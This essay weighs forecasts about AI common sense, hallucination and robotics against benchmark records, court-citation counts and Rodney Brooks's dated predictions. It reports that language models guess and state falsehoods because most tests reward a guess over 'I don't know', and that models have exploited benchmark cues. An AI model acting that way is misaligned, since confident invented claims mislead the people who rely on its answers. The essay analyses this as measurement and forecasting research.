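SimpleBench is convenient for checking the trend method because its record-holders in three successive years all date from June. Its leaderboard lists 27.5% for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.4% for the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter, lists Claude Fable's 81.9% in June 2026 as the next record after Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%.

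A forecaster in June 2025 would have seen the odds of a correct answer rise from 0.275/0.725 = 0.38 to 0.624/0.376 = 1.66, increasing by a factor of about 4.4. Another year at that rate would give odds of 7.26, or a score of 87.9%.

| Method | Prediction for June 2026 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 62.4% | −19.5 |
| Multiply the odds by 4.4 again | 87.9% | +6.0 |
| The same, after removing lucky guesses | 92.4% | +10.5 |
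| Add another 34.9 points | 97.3% | +15.4 |

The third method corrects for random guessing, which scores one in six. It converts each score s into (s − 1/6)/(1 − 1/6), extrapolates the odds of that number and converts the result back. This calculation is better in principle but did worse here, and one year is too little evidence to prefer either method. Repeating the last score did worst. It had done well for Thomas and colleagues because their models stayed the same while the questions changed.

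The odds method missed by 0.47 in log-odds, close to the typical error of 0.5 assumed in the earlier invented example. A forecaster who assumed a typical error of 0.5 would have given a 76% chance that some model would beat the human score of 83.7% by the end of June 2026. None did, so that forecast has a squared error of 0.58, even though the predicted score of 87.9% was only six points too high. Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 76.4% in November 2025, accounts for 14 of the 19.5 points gained over the year.

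The same approach would have badly underestimated progress on Winograd schemas. The best results were 58% in 2016 and 57.1% in 2018, on slightly different problems, so a line through them would have been as flat as the early scores on ARC-AGI-3. A year later, the best result was 90.1%.

### The forecasts

Some early forecasts were about the test itself. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who was building the Winograd collection, that engineers would find clever techniques to beat it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The researcher Ed Hovy thought that a smart graduate student with enough resources could probably solve it. Kocijan and colleagues judge that both were right. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%. But neither forecast had a deadline, and anyone who believes the 2019 models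 understood the sentences would reject the verdict on Hofstadter's.

On Christmas Day 2022, about three months before GPT-4 came out, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus published seven predictions about it. Marcus (2022), in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, said that the model would:

1. make stupid errors that are hard to foresee;
2. reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world;
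3. hallucinate often;
4. produce output that other programs could not reliably use;
5. fall short of general intelligence, and be unable to guide a versatile household robot;
6. leave the problem of aligning AI with human values unsolved;
7. prove to be only part of the eventual route to general AI.

The second prediction is the one most directly about common sense. Marcus expected GPT-4 to solve many individual items from older benchmarks but to "still get tripped up", particularly in longer and more complex scenarios. The first half forecast progress, and the near-human scores of 2023 bear it out. SimpleBench later supplied good evidence for the second half. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, scored 25.1% on it, where guessing would give 16.7%. But SimpleBench was compiled after Marcus made his forecast, from questions that models found hard. No score on a named test could have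 proved him wrong at the time.

When OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024, Marcus similarly predicted that its trouble with physics would not go away. In his list for 2025, he judged that this had held so far and predicted, with medium confidence, that Sora would "continue to have trouble with physics". He named changes of state (such as melting) and the persistence of objects as likely weak spots for Google's rival system, Veo 2. The same list includes the high-confidence prediction "Reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI." In August 2025 he reissued the GPT-4 essay for GPT-5, disclosing that he had replaced the model's name throughout and changed little else.

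Daniel Kokotajlo made a different kind of forecast in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021. He predicted that people would argue over whether language models have common sense, and they did. A judge can check that the argument took place without deciding who is right.

### Whether the skill was gained

Both sides agree that scores have risen, but they disagree about what a correct answer is evidence of. In an exchange that began before GPT-4, the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus' earlier lists. Marcus accepted that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

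Sceptics can point to SWAG as a clear case in which a model could find most of the answers without reading the questions. Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on the endings alone, without the scenes they completed. It scored 74.8%, compared with 86.7% when it had the full question and 25% for random guessing among the four options. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it still scored 60.4%. BERT had mostly learned to tell human-written endings from machine-written ones. After training on SWAG, it scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which tests the same skill.

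*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) criticises HellaSwag's grammatical errors and warns that the test loses its validity if models can infer answers without the context. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes how Chizhov and colleagues replaced the scene with irrelevant text and found that models often still chose the same ending. Their cleaned version, GoldenSwag, keeps about 1,500 of some 10,000 questions. The survey also cites Davis's review of 139 common-sense benchmarks, which found noisy labels, narrow coverage and unclear definitions throughout the field.

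The evidence that models memorised the items is weaker. *WinoWhat* paraphrased the WinoGrande questions, and every model tested did worse on the new versions, in every category of common sense. Although this looks like a sign of memorisation, the paper found very little memorisation when it checked whether the original questions appeared in training data, and concluded that something else must explain the drop. The models may depend on particular phrasing, which would still be a weakness, since a person who understands a sentence should also understand a paraphrase of it.

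Gevers and Daelemans tested more directly whether a model that does well on a common-sense benchmark also does well on other tasks that call for common sense. They gave 23 open models from six families four well-known benchmarks, revised versions of all four, and eight further tasks, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and keeping track of physical changes in a story. Larger models tend to be better at everything, so they also measured grammar, mathematics and science as controls. They fitted a statistical model to five families, used it to predict the sixth, and checked whether adding the common-sense scores improved on predictions from model size and the controls alone.

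The improvement was consistent for only a few tasks, most clearly a test of characters' false beliefs and the one on physical changes. Sarcasm remained hard to predict. The benchmarks rarely predicted best in their own domain; Social IQA, for example, was not especially good at predicting performance on social tasks. The revised benchmarks mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals and predicted the other tasks no better, which suggests that removing faulty questions isn't enough to make a benchmark predictive. The study covered only small and middle-sized models, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and one of its eight tasks has only 31 items. It is good evidence that a high HellaSwag score is a poor measure of common sense in general, but it can't show how much common sense the leading models of 2026 have.

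Newly written questions give more direct evidence about those models. For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions in 20 categories and tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One question is whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. It resembles the Car Wash Test, in which the firm Opper AI asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash and most said to walk. The best model on *BrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, scored 80.3%. On questions like the one about the rental car, the eight models averaged 40%. All eight models failed three of the 100 questions every time. The average score was 64.0% on a Chinese translation and 66.6% in English, so the failures don't come from English wording.

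These results make the models look worse than they are. The 40% average includes two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, that scored zero in that category; the other six averaged about 53%. Each category has only five questions, and Tang built the categories around failures that people had already noticed in language models, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. Tang also had no formal human baseline. The number of runs per question is unclear, because Tang describes ten but reports a total of 300 responses per model, which implies three. The published changes in category scores, such as 26.7 and 13.3 points, are possible with three runs of five questions but not with ten. The number of runs affects Tang's measure of consistency, the share of questions that a model always answers correctly, because a model is more likely to answer correctly three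 times in a row than ten.

The same benchmark can also support the view that models have gained the skill. GPT-4o scored 39.7% and its successor GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, a rise of 31 points on questions designed to expose the weaknesses of language models. The top score on SimpleBench, whose questions were also chosen because models got them wrong, rose from 27.5% to 81.9% in two years. The odd endings in SWAG and the typing errors in HellaSwag cannot explain these gains. Developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles once the failures became well known, but learning to handle a whole type of puzzle is at least part of the skill.

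Extra reasoning time explains little of the gain on *BrainBench*. It added 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, and it lowered scores in some categories. GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions that invite a naive mistake about physics fell by 26.7 points, but that is only four answers out of 15, with three runs per question.

Models seem to have improved a great deal at everyday reasoning since 2022 while still making mistakes that most adults would not. The old benchmarks are poor evidence for either claim, because models could pass them partly by exploiting clues and a high score on them predicts little else. The newer trick questions are better evidence of improvement than of how much is left to fix, because their writers choose questions that models fail.

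### Forecasts that remain open

"Reasoning flubs will continue" comes true if one model makes one notable mistake, so it was close to certain when Marcus wrote it. Yet anyone who takes it to mean that models won't improve can call it false. The prediction about Sora and the second half of the 2022 prediction about GPT-4 are ambiguous in the same way. Marcus counts such forecasts as successes, and he gives himself 16 out of 17 for the high-confidence part of his 2025 list. Optimistic forecasts can be just as ambiguous. If someone had predicted at the start of 2019 that machines would acquire common sense that year, a supporter could have cited the 90.1% on Winograd schemas and a critic the 47.3% on HellaSwag.

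The reasoning forecast would have been scorable if it had said, "No model will reach the human score of 83.7% on SimpleBench by 31 December 2025." That statement was true, since the record was still 79.6% when Claude Fable broke it in June 2026. The same statement with a deadline of 31 December 2026 will be false if the September scores reported by Tabbit are correct, whereas Marcus' original sentence would count as true in both years.

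A forecast about Sora would need a fixed set of prompts, perhaps a hundred scenes in which ice melts or a ball rolls behind a box and comes out again. Human judges who don't know which system made each video could count the videos with physical errors. The current version's error rate would be the baseline, and a forecaster could then predict whether that rate would halve within a year.

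## Hallucination

Hallucination has attracted more forecasts with deadlines than common sense has. From 2023 onwards, technology executives predicted when the problem would be gone, sceptics predicted it would persist beyond a given year, and forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold assigned probabilities to particular outcomes. All the deadlines in the table have passed.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Deadline |
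|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman, as Marcus recalls it | 2023 | Hallucinations will go away | Three months later |
| Sam Altman | June 2023 | "A much, much better place" | December 2024 to June 2025 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | June 2023 | Largely eliminated | "By 2025" |
| Mustafa Suleyman | October 2023 | Largely eliminated | About October 2025 |
| Emily Bender | August 2023 | "This isn't fixable" | None |
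| Raza Habib | April 2024 | Solved | April 2025 |
| Gary Marcus | For 2024 | No robust solution | End of 2024 |
| Gary Marcus | For 2025 | Will "continue to haunt" generative AI | End of 2025 |
| Metaculus crowd | December 2024 | 80% chance that OpenAI cuts hallucinations fivefold from GPT-4 | June 2025 |
| Manifold traders | November 2025 | 8% chance that the problem is fixed | End of 2025 |

The shortest deadline for hallucinations to "go away" is the least well documented. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus recalls that Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet him any amount and then turned down a stake of $100,000. Marcus was Hoffman's opponent, and his account doesn't define "go away".

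Suleyman's "by 2025" could mean by the start or the end of that year. He was clearer about timing in October 2023, when he said developers would "largely eliminate hallucinations entirely", probably within two years (The Economic Club of New York, 2023). However, "largely" and "entirely" leave the extent unclear. He expected models to become far more controllable, and noted that each generation used about ten times as much computation as the one before. Hoffman and Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI, so their optimism is hardly independent.

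On a visit to Delhi, Altman, the head of OpenAI, was asked about recipes invented by AI. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes his estimate that the problem would improve in "a year and a half, two years". He did not promise to eliminate it, but he added that by then "we won't still talk about these".

Habib gave a technical reason for his forecast in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024). He said that a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are true until developers fine-tune it on human preferences. A model therefore starts out with the information it needs to recognise a doubtful answer, and Habib thought developers only had to find out how to preserve it. The headline calls him a researcher, but the article says he had been a research intern at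 Google before founding the start-up Humanloop.

Bender argued that language models produce likely strings of words, and that any true statement among them is true by chance. She acknowledged that developers could tune models to be right more often, but predicted that the remaining errors would probably be more obscure and harder for readers to notice. That prediction is easier to check than the claim "This isn't fixable".

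Marcus made the 2025 forecast with high confidence, after judging that his forecast for 2024 had held. He did not define a robust solution or say how rare hallucinations would have to become before they were no longer a problem.

Metaculus had a crowd of only 47 forecasters on its fivefold question when the Metaculus forecast stood at 80%. The site also calculates a baseline score, which averages a forecast's quality over the life of a question. For a yes-or-no question, the score at any moment is

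100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability given to the outcome that happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The question resolved No, and Metaculus gives the crowd a score of −85.7. A constant forecast with that score would have had p = 2^(−1.857), or about 28% on No and 72% on Yes. The 80% was therefore no brief lapse. The crowd had leaned towards the wrong answer for much of the question's two years, and its final 10% came too late to help much.

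Manifold's traders were far more sceptical about a complete fix. They put the probability at 5% in June 2025 and 8% that November, and even 8% looks high given the market creator's strict test.

### How testers count hallucinations

In closed-book tests, a model answers short factual questions from memory, without web search. SimpleQA covers many subjects, while PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, contains questions about people. A grader marks each reply as right, wrong or declined.

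Document-summary tests don't require a model to recall facts from training. The tester gives the model a text and asks for a summary that uses only information from it. A person or a second model then checks the summary's claims against the text. Good factual recall is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on such a test. OpenAI draws a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world.

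AA-Omniscience is also closed-book, but guessing can lower a model's score on its index, which can't happen on a test that reports only accuracy.

When a model declines fewer questions, its share of right answers and its share of wrong ones can both rise. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Their system card, the safety and performance document that accompanies a release, compared them with the older o1 on PersonQA.

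| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which produces more accurate claims as well as more false ones. The smaller o4-mini was worse on both measures, which more guessing can't fully explain, so it evidently also knew less.

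The change would look even larger with Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, which divides wrong answers by all the questions the model failed to answer correctly. By that definition, o1's rate would be 30% (16/53) and o3's would be 80% (33/41). If a forecaster wrote only "the hallucination rate will double", the judge would have to choose between a rise from 16% to 33% and one from 30% to 80%.

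### From GPT-5 to Gemini 4 Carbon

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. AI Workstation's *You can start trusting what AI says* (2025), an anonymous timeline of AI news, describes the launch as "80% fewer hallucinations" without giving the baseline. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5's replies in thinking mode were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error, on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT traffic and with web search on. Without thinking mode, they were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain one.

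The larger figure therefore uses a baseline model that had done worse than its predecessor on PersonQA. An 80% cut is a fivefold reduction, the same factor as in the Metaculus question, but it came about five weeks after that question's deadline. Even if it had come in time, it might not have changed the answer, because the Metaculus baseline was GPT-4 at its release and OpenAI ran the comparison itself.

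Without search, the same generation of models had different results on SimpleQA. Of the two small OpenAI models compared, one gave fewer wrong answers because it declined more questions. The web-search comparison doesn't show how much of the 80% came from better knowledge, successful searches or greater caution.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from HalluHard, a test by Swiss and German researchers. It contrasts them with a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was saying by early 2026 that language models no longer hallucinate. HalluHard has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a separate model asks two follow-up questions after each. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, while GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated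 in 53.8% and 38.2%. Because GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than Claude only when neither had web search, a forecast about which developer will lead needs to specify whether the models can search.

The researchers also checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. On research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of invented references from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of claims that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported claims went from about twice as common as invented references to about four times as common. A reader can often catch an invented reference by following the link, but catching an unsupported claim requires reading the source.

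These rates don't measure how often people encounter hallucinations in everyday use, and they are high partly because the questions are meant to be hard. The rates are still a serious problem for Huang's claim.

Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which tests models without search, varied widely in 2026. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record low of 22% in March, although it was well behind the leaders on general ability. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June blog post by arrowtsx (2026), listed 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for the open model GLM-5.2. These figures are second-hand, and Artificial Analysis itself later gave 63.6% for Fable 5.

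arrowtsx concludes that large models learn always to have an answer. HalluHard seems to contradict this, since larger models within a family hallucinated less: 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, for example, against 71.8% for GPT-5. But the two tests divide by different things. Artificial Analysis leaves out every question that the model gets right. A large model with 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86% is wrong on 0.43 × 0.86, or 37%, of all questions. A small one with 20% accuracy and a rate of 50% is wrong on 40%. The large model bluffs more often when it doesn't know, yet produces slightly fewer false answers in total.

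The newest figures are for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on version 1.1 of the benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives it the top index score, 54. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that 4.2% is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The accuracy threshold matters because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

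The index and the rate together imply an accuracy. If c is the share of right answers, the share of wrong ones is 0.042 × (1 − c), and

c − 0.042 × (1 − c) = 0.54,

so c is about 56%. Carbon gave wrong answers to only about 2% of the questions and declined, or got partly right, the other 42%. Someone who takes "solved" to mean that a model seldom states a falsehood could say that Carbon comes close on this test. Someone who wants the right answer gets it a little over half the time.

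From March to November the published record fell from 22% to 4.2%, also roughly a fivefold reduction. The comparison is loose because the version changed, and a less knowledgeable model excluded by the accuracy condition may have an even lower rate. Still, a forecaster in March who expected only a small improvement by the end of the year would have been badly wrong.

### Why models guess

In the September 2025 paper that OpenAI published with its SimpleQA comparison, Adam Kalai and three colleagues explain that hallucinations arise in pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Hallucinations persist after post-training, when developers adjust the model to give useful answers, because most tests reward guessing.

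The first part of the argument compares producing a true statement with recognising one. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. The paper imagines a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random picks from E. A pretrained model can take this quiz if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. If q is the share of quiz items that the model gets wrong, the share of false statements in its own output satisfies

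error rate ≥ 2q − |V|/|E| − δ.

The second term is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones, as with a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to shrink this gap, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

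So a well-calibrated model that often can't tell true statements from false ones must also produce false ones. If the facts follow no pattern and the model has never seen them, it can do no better than chance on the quiz, so q is close to ½ and the error rate is close to 1.

Birthdays are facts of this kind, and the paper derives a second bound for them. It uses the singleton rate s, the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. With N training examples and w possible wrong answers to each question, the bound is

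error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. Suppose there are a billion examples, 20% of them are singletons, w is 364 and δ is zero. The second and third terms are then about half a percentage point each, so the model must be wrong at least 19% of the time, even if every statement in its training text was true. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would tell us nothing.

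### Grading and the value of a guess

The second part of the argument is that a test's scoring can reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% confident in its best answer to each of 100 questions, guessing every time would earn it about 30 points and produce about 70 false answers. A model that answered "I don't know" every time would score 0 and rank lower.

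OpenAI's authors propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 | Guess |
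| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | Decline |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | Decline |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each error, so a model scores best on the index by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular tests, including GPQA and the coding test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some made-up information. The paper therefore argues that adding another hallucination test would do little while the tests that decide a model's reputation keep rewarding guesses.

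### What this implies for a one-year forecast

The lower bounds apply to pretrained models, and the paper states that hallucinations are inevitable only for those, so the bounds don't prove Bender right. Its counterexample is a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to anything else. Such a system never hallucinates, but it's of little use to most people. A forecast that hallucinations will be eliminated therefore needs to specify how many questions the model must still answer.

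The paper also partly supports Habib's reasoning. It reproduces OpenAI's data showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. But preserving calibration would not be enough, because the first bound shows that a well-calibrated pretrained model will still state falsehoods. Developers have to train the model to decline to answer when its confidence is low, and accept that it will answer fewer questions.

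Hallucination rates can change quickly in either direction because they depend partly on what developers reward in post-training, which can change from one release to the next. On PersonQA the rate doubled from o1 to o3, and on SimpleQA wrong answers fell by about two thirds from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini. A trend line through a few earlier models would have predicted neither change. Before forecasting a rate, it makes sense to check whether the tests that developers compete on have started to penalise errors. Accuracy without search probably changes more slowly, since a model can hallucinate less by learning to decline questions, without learning any new facts.

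One objection to this account is that it puts too much weight on tests. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders of Harvard Business School and the software marketplace G2 says, "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." If customers prefer a confident answer, developers may keep rewarding guesses regardless of how leaderboards score them. The paper proves that guessing is the best policy under all-or-nothing grading, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in real products comes from grading.

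Another objection is that a model that can search for a birthday doesn't need to have memorised it, so the singleton rate matters less. OpenAI's paper responds that the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and that search may not prevent mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word. In HalluHard, models also misdescribed sources that did exist, which rare facts can't explain.

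Atsushi Suzuki, a mathematician at the University of Hong Kong, objects to drawing practical conclusions from proofs that hallucination is inevitable. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, he accepts that some hallucinations will always be possible but argues that they can be made so rare that their inevitability doesn't explain the failures people see in practice. If he is right, sceptics who say hallucinations will never disappear and optimists who expect them to be largely eliminated could both be correct.

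The authors acknowledge that their analysis simplifies by treating a biography with one wrong date like one that is invented throughout, and by ignoring replies that hedge or ask for clarification. It is therefore of little use for forecasting whether hallucinations will become less serious, as opposed to less frequent.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide an indicator of hallucination outside the laboratory. Lawyers who rely on a chatbot sometimes cite cases that don't exist, and judges and opponents have good reason to look them up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal decisions that deal with such citations. According to Axios, it had more than 30 entries for May 2025.

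Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI hallucinations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Voss is a secondary source, so the exact totals may be off, but a counting error is unlikely to explain an increase this large.

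It would be wrong to conclude that models had become eight times worse. The totals are cumulative, so they can only rise. The tracker added about 1,400 cases in the year to June 2026, compared with about 200 in all the time before. Even the yearly number is a product of several things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share that nobody corrects × share that a court notices and the tracker records.

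If the share of AI-assisted filings with an invented citation fell by half over the year, the other three factors together must have grown at least 14-fold, because the number of new cases was about seven times the earlier total. More lawyers using chatbots could account for much of that growth, as could judges becoming more suspicious and the tracker becoming better known. The count alone can't separate these causes. Court decisions also come months after the filings, so some of the cases from 2026 involve models from 2025.

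The number of cases could also fall without any improvement in the models, if lawyers began to check every citation. A rate would measure the models better, and someone could estimate it by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings that disclose AI use. The raw count is the better measure of harm to courts, and "more than 1,000 new US cases in 2027" would be a reasonable question if it named the tracker.

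CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) offers similar evidence, though without a count. It describes an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, which found that AI-written news timelines on the betting site Polymarket misattributed reports and cited stories that didn't exist. Hallucinations were therefore still reaching the public in August 2026, but the analysis doesn't measure how often the best models produce them, since a company may use a cheaper model or check its output poorly.

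### Which forecasts came true

All the predictions that hallucination would be solved by a certain date were wrong. Hoffman's three months ended long before any of the improvements described here. Habib's year ended on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, which hallucinated at twice o1's rate on PersonQA. Suleyman's two years ended in October 2025, a month after OpenAI's researchers wrote that the latest models still hallucinated. "Largely eliminated" is a poor description of a problem that affected almost a third of cases in HalluHard's best result a few months later, though Suleyman's defenders could argue that the tests use unusually hard questions and that ordinary users with web search saw far fewer errors.

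The optimists did much better if the forecasts are read as predictions of improvement, but the clearest gains came after Altman's window of December 2024 to June 2025, with GPT-5 and then the models of 2026. Metaculus had already accepted in May 2024 that an OpenAI model significantly improved on GPT-4's factual accuracy, but the fivefold reduction hadn't arrived by the end of June 2025, so Altman's "much, much better" is arguable. His remark that people would have stopped talking about hallucinations was wrong.

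Marcus correctly predicted in both years that hallucination would not be solved. His forecasts allowed for almost any amount of improvement, so they would have been little help to someone deciding how far to trust a model in 2025. They were at least in the right direction when the Metaculus crowd gave a dramatic reduction an 80% chance.

Bender set no deadline when she said "This isn't fixable", and the evidence so far fits both her view and the view that a fix is taking longer than the optimists expected. Her prediction about which errors would remain has more support. In HalluHard, web search removed most of the invented references but left many claims that cite real sources that don't support them.

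## Embodiment

Forecasts about robots mix three different things: what a robot can do in a demonstration, what it does reliably without human help, and how many robots customers buy or put to work. A gain in one needn't bring a gain in the others. Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its warehouses, but most of them have little autonomy. The company Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key, but its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time across the set of challenges that included this task. Both examples come from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI. In *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, an industry report on humanoid robots, Shimel (2026) cares most about customers who pay repeatedly for useful work "without a human quietly standing behind the curtain".

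Neo, a household humanoid from 1X Technologies, shows how far sales, demonstrations and unaided work can diverge. According to The Robot Report (2026), 1X opened orders in late 2025 and expected to ship the first robots to American homes in 2026. Neo costs $20,000, or $500 a month. By early 2026, 1X had shown it watering plants on film, but Rivière and Denain note that the robot does not appear to have been acting on its own, so the film is not evidence that it could do the job without an operator. A forecast of "household robots in 2026" could therefore be right about sales and demonstrations but wrong about unaided work.

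### Rodney Brooks' dated predictions

Rodney Brooks has worked on humanoid robots since 1992, first at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later at Rethink Robotics, which delivered thousands of them to factories. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. His labels are NET (no earlier than a given year), BY (by a given year) and NIML (not in my lifetime, meaning not before 2050, when he turns 95). *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is the eighth review. The table lists the dated robotics and AI predictions that describe an ability, with his comments from 2026.

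| Ability | Date given in 2018 | Brooks' view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Suction grippers much better, jointed hands very slow to improve |
| Robot that gets around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demo that copes with even one step |
| Robot that physically helps the elderly with several tasks | NET 2028 | Not even one task solidly demonstrated |
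| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No plausible demo |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | "I was too optimistic" |
| AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands its own existence or that of humans, as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

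A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction fails only if the event comes early, so a forecaster who picks a distant enough year is unlikely to be wrong. How much credit a correct prediction deserves depends on what other people expected. The prediction that no laboratory would show home navigation before 2026 held for eight years. Someone who gave the demonstration a 25% chance each year would have put the probability of eight years without one at 0.75⁸, or 10%, while a sceptic who gave it 3% a year would have put it at 0.97⁸, or 78%. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by about eight to one. A single year without a demonstration would favour the sceptic by only 0.97/0.75, or 1.3 to one, so we learn very little when a year-ahead forecast of this kind comes true.

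Brooks judges that his predictions "held up pretty well", though he was a little too optimistic overall. Strictly speaking, he missed on the conversational agent. ChatGPT can hold a spoken conversation, but in his view it still lacks a lasting memory. He calls himself "an extreme optimist" about electric cars, which he expected to reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027 and which were under 8.5% in 2025. He also says he was way too optimistic about landing cargo on Mars, which he had predicted for no earlier than 2026. He says he nearly made a wrong forecast in 2018, when he almost named a date for Bitcoin to fall to $200, but he left it out because he knew too little about that market.

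For some entries he created a verdict called "hemming and hawing", for cases where a promised technology seems to have arrived but depends on human help that the companies don't disclose. This verdict is fair when the original promise was full autonomy. But it also gives the forecaster a way to avoid being marked wrong, and 2018 wording such as "driverless" leaves room for argument about when it applies.

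In August 2026, Brooks retired the long tables of predictions because few dates remained and the technologies had developed in directions nobody expected. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* settles seven more entries ahead of time. Two of them are in robotics, where he declares that neither the helper for the elderly nor the parcel carrier will be in use before 2028. He made both calls about 18 months early because eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. One entry in the space table failed outright, since he had expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026 and both companies in that business have paused their flights.

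The same post says that the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger", since nobody has demonstrated the ability in a laboratory. Taken literally, a "no earlier than" (NET) date becomes safer when progress is lacking, so Brooks evidently also reads his NET dates as rough guesses at when things will arrive. Several have held as limits but done badly as guesses. Anyone comparing him with the optimists should decide beforehand which reading to score.

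### Why he expects hands to stay clumsy

In March 2025 he added a prediction that, over the decade to January 2036, the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. The forecast therefore has the same weakness as Marcus' "reasoning flubs", because it sets a limit but includes no way to measure the distance to it.

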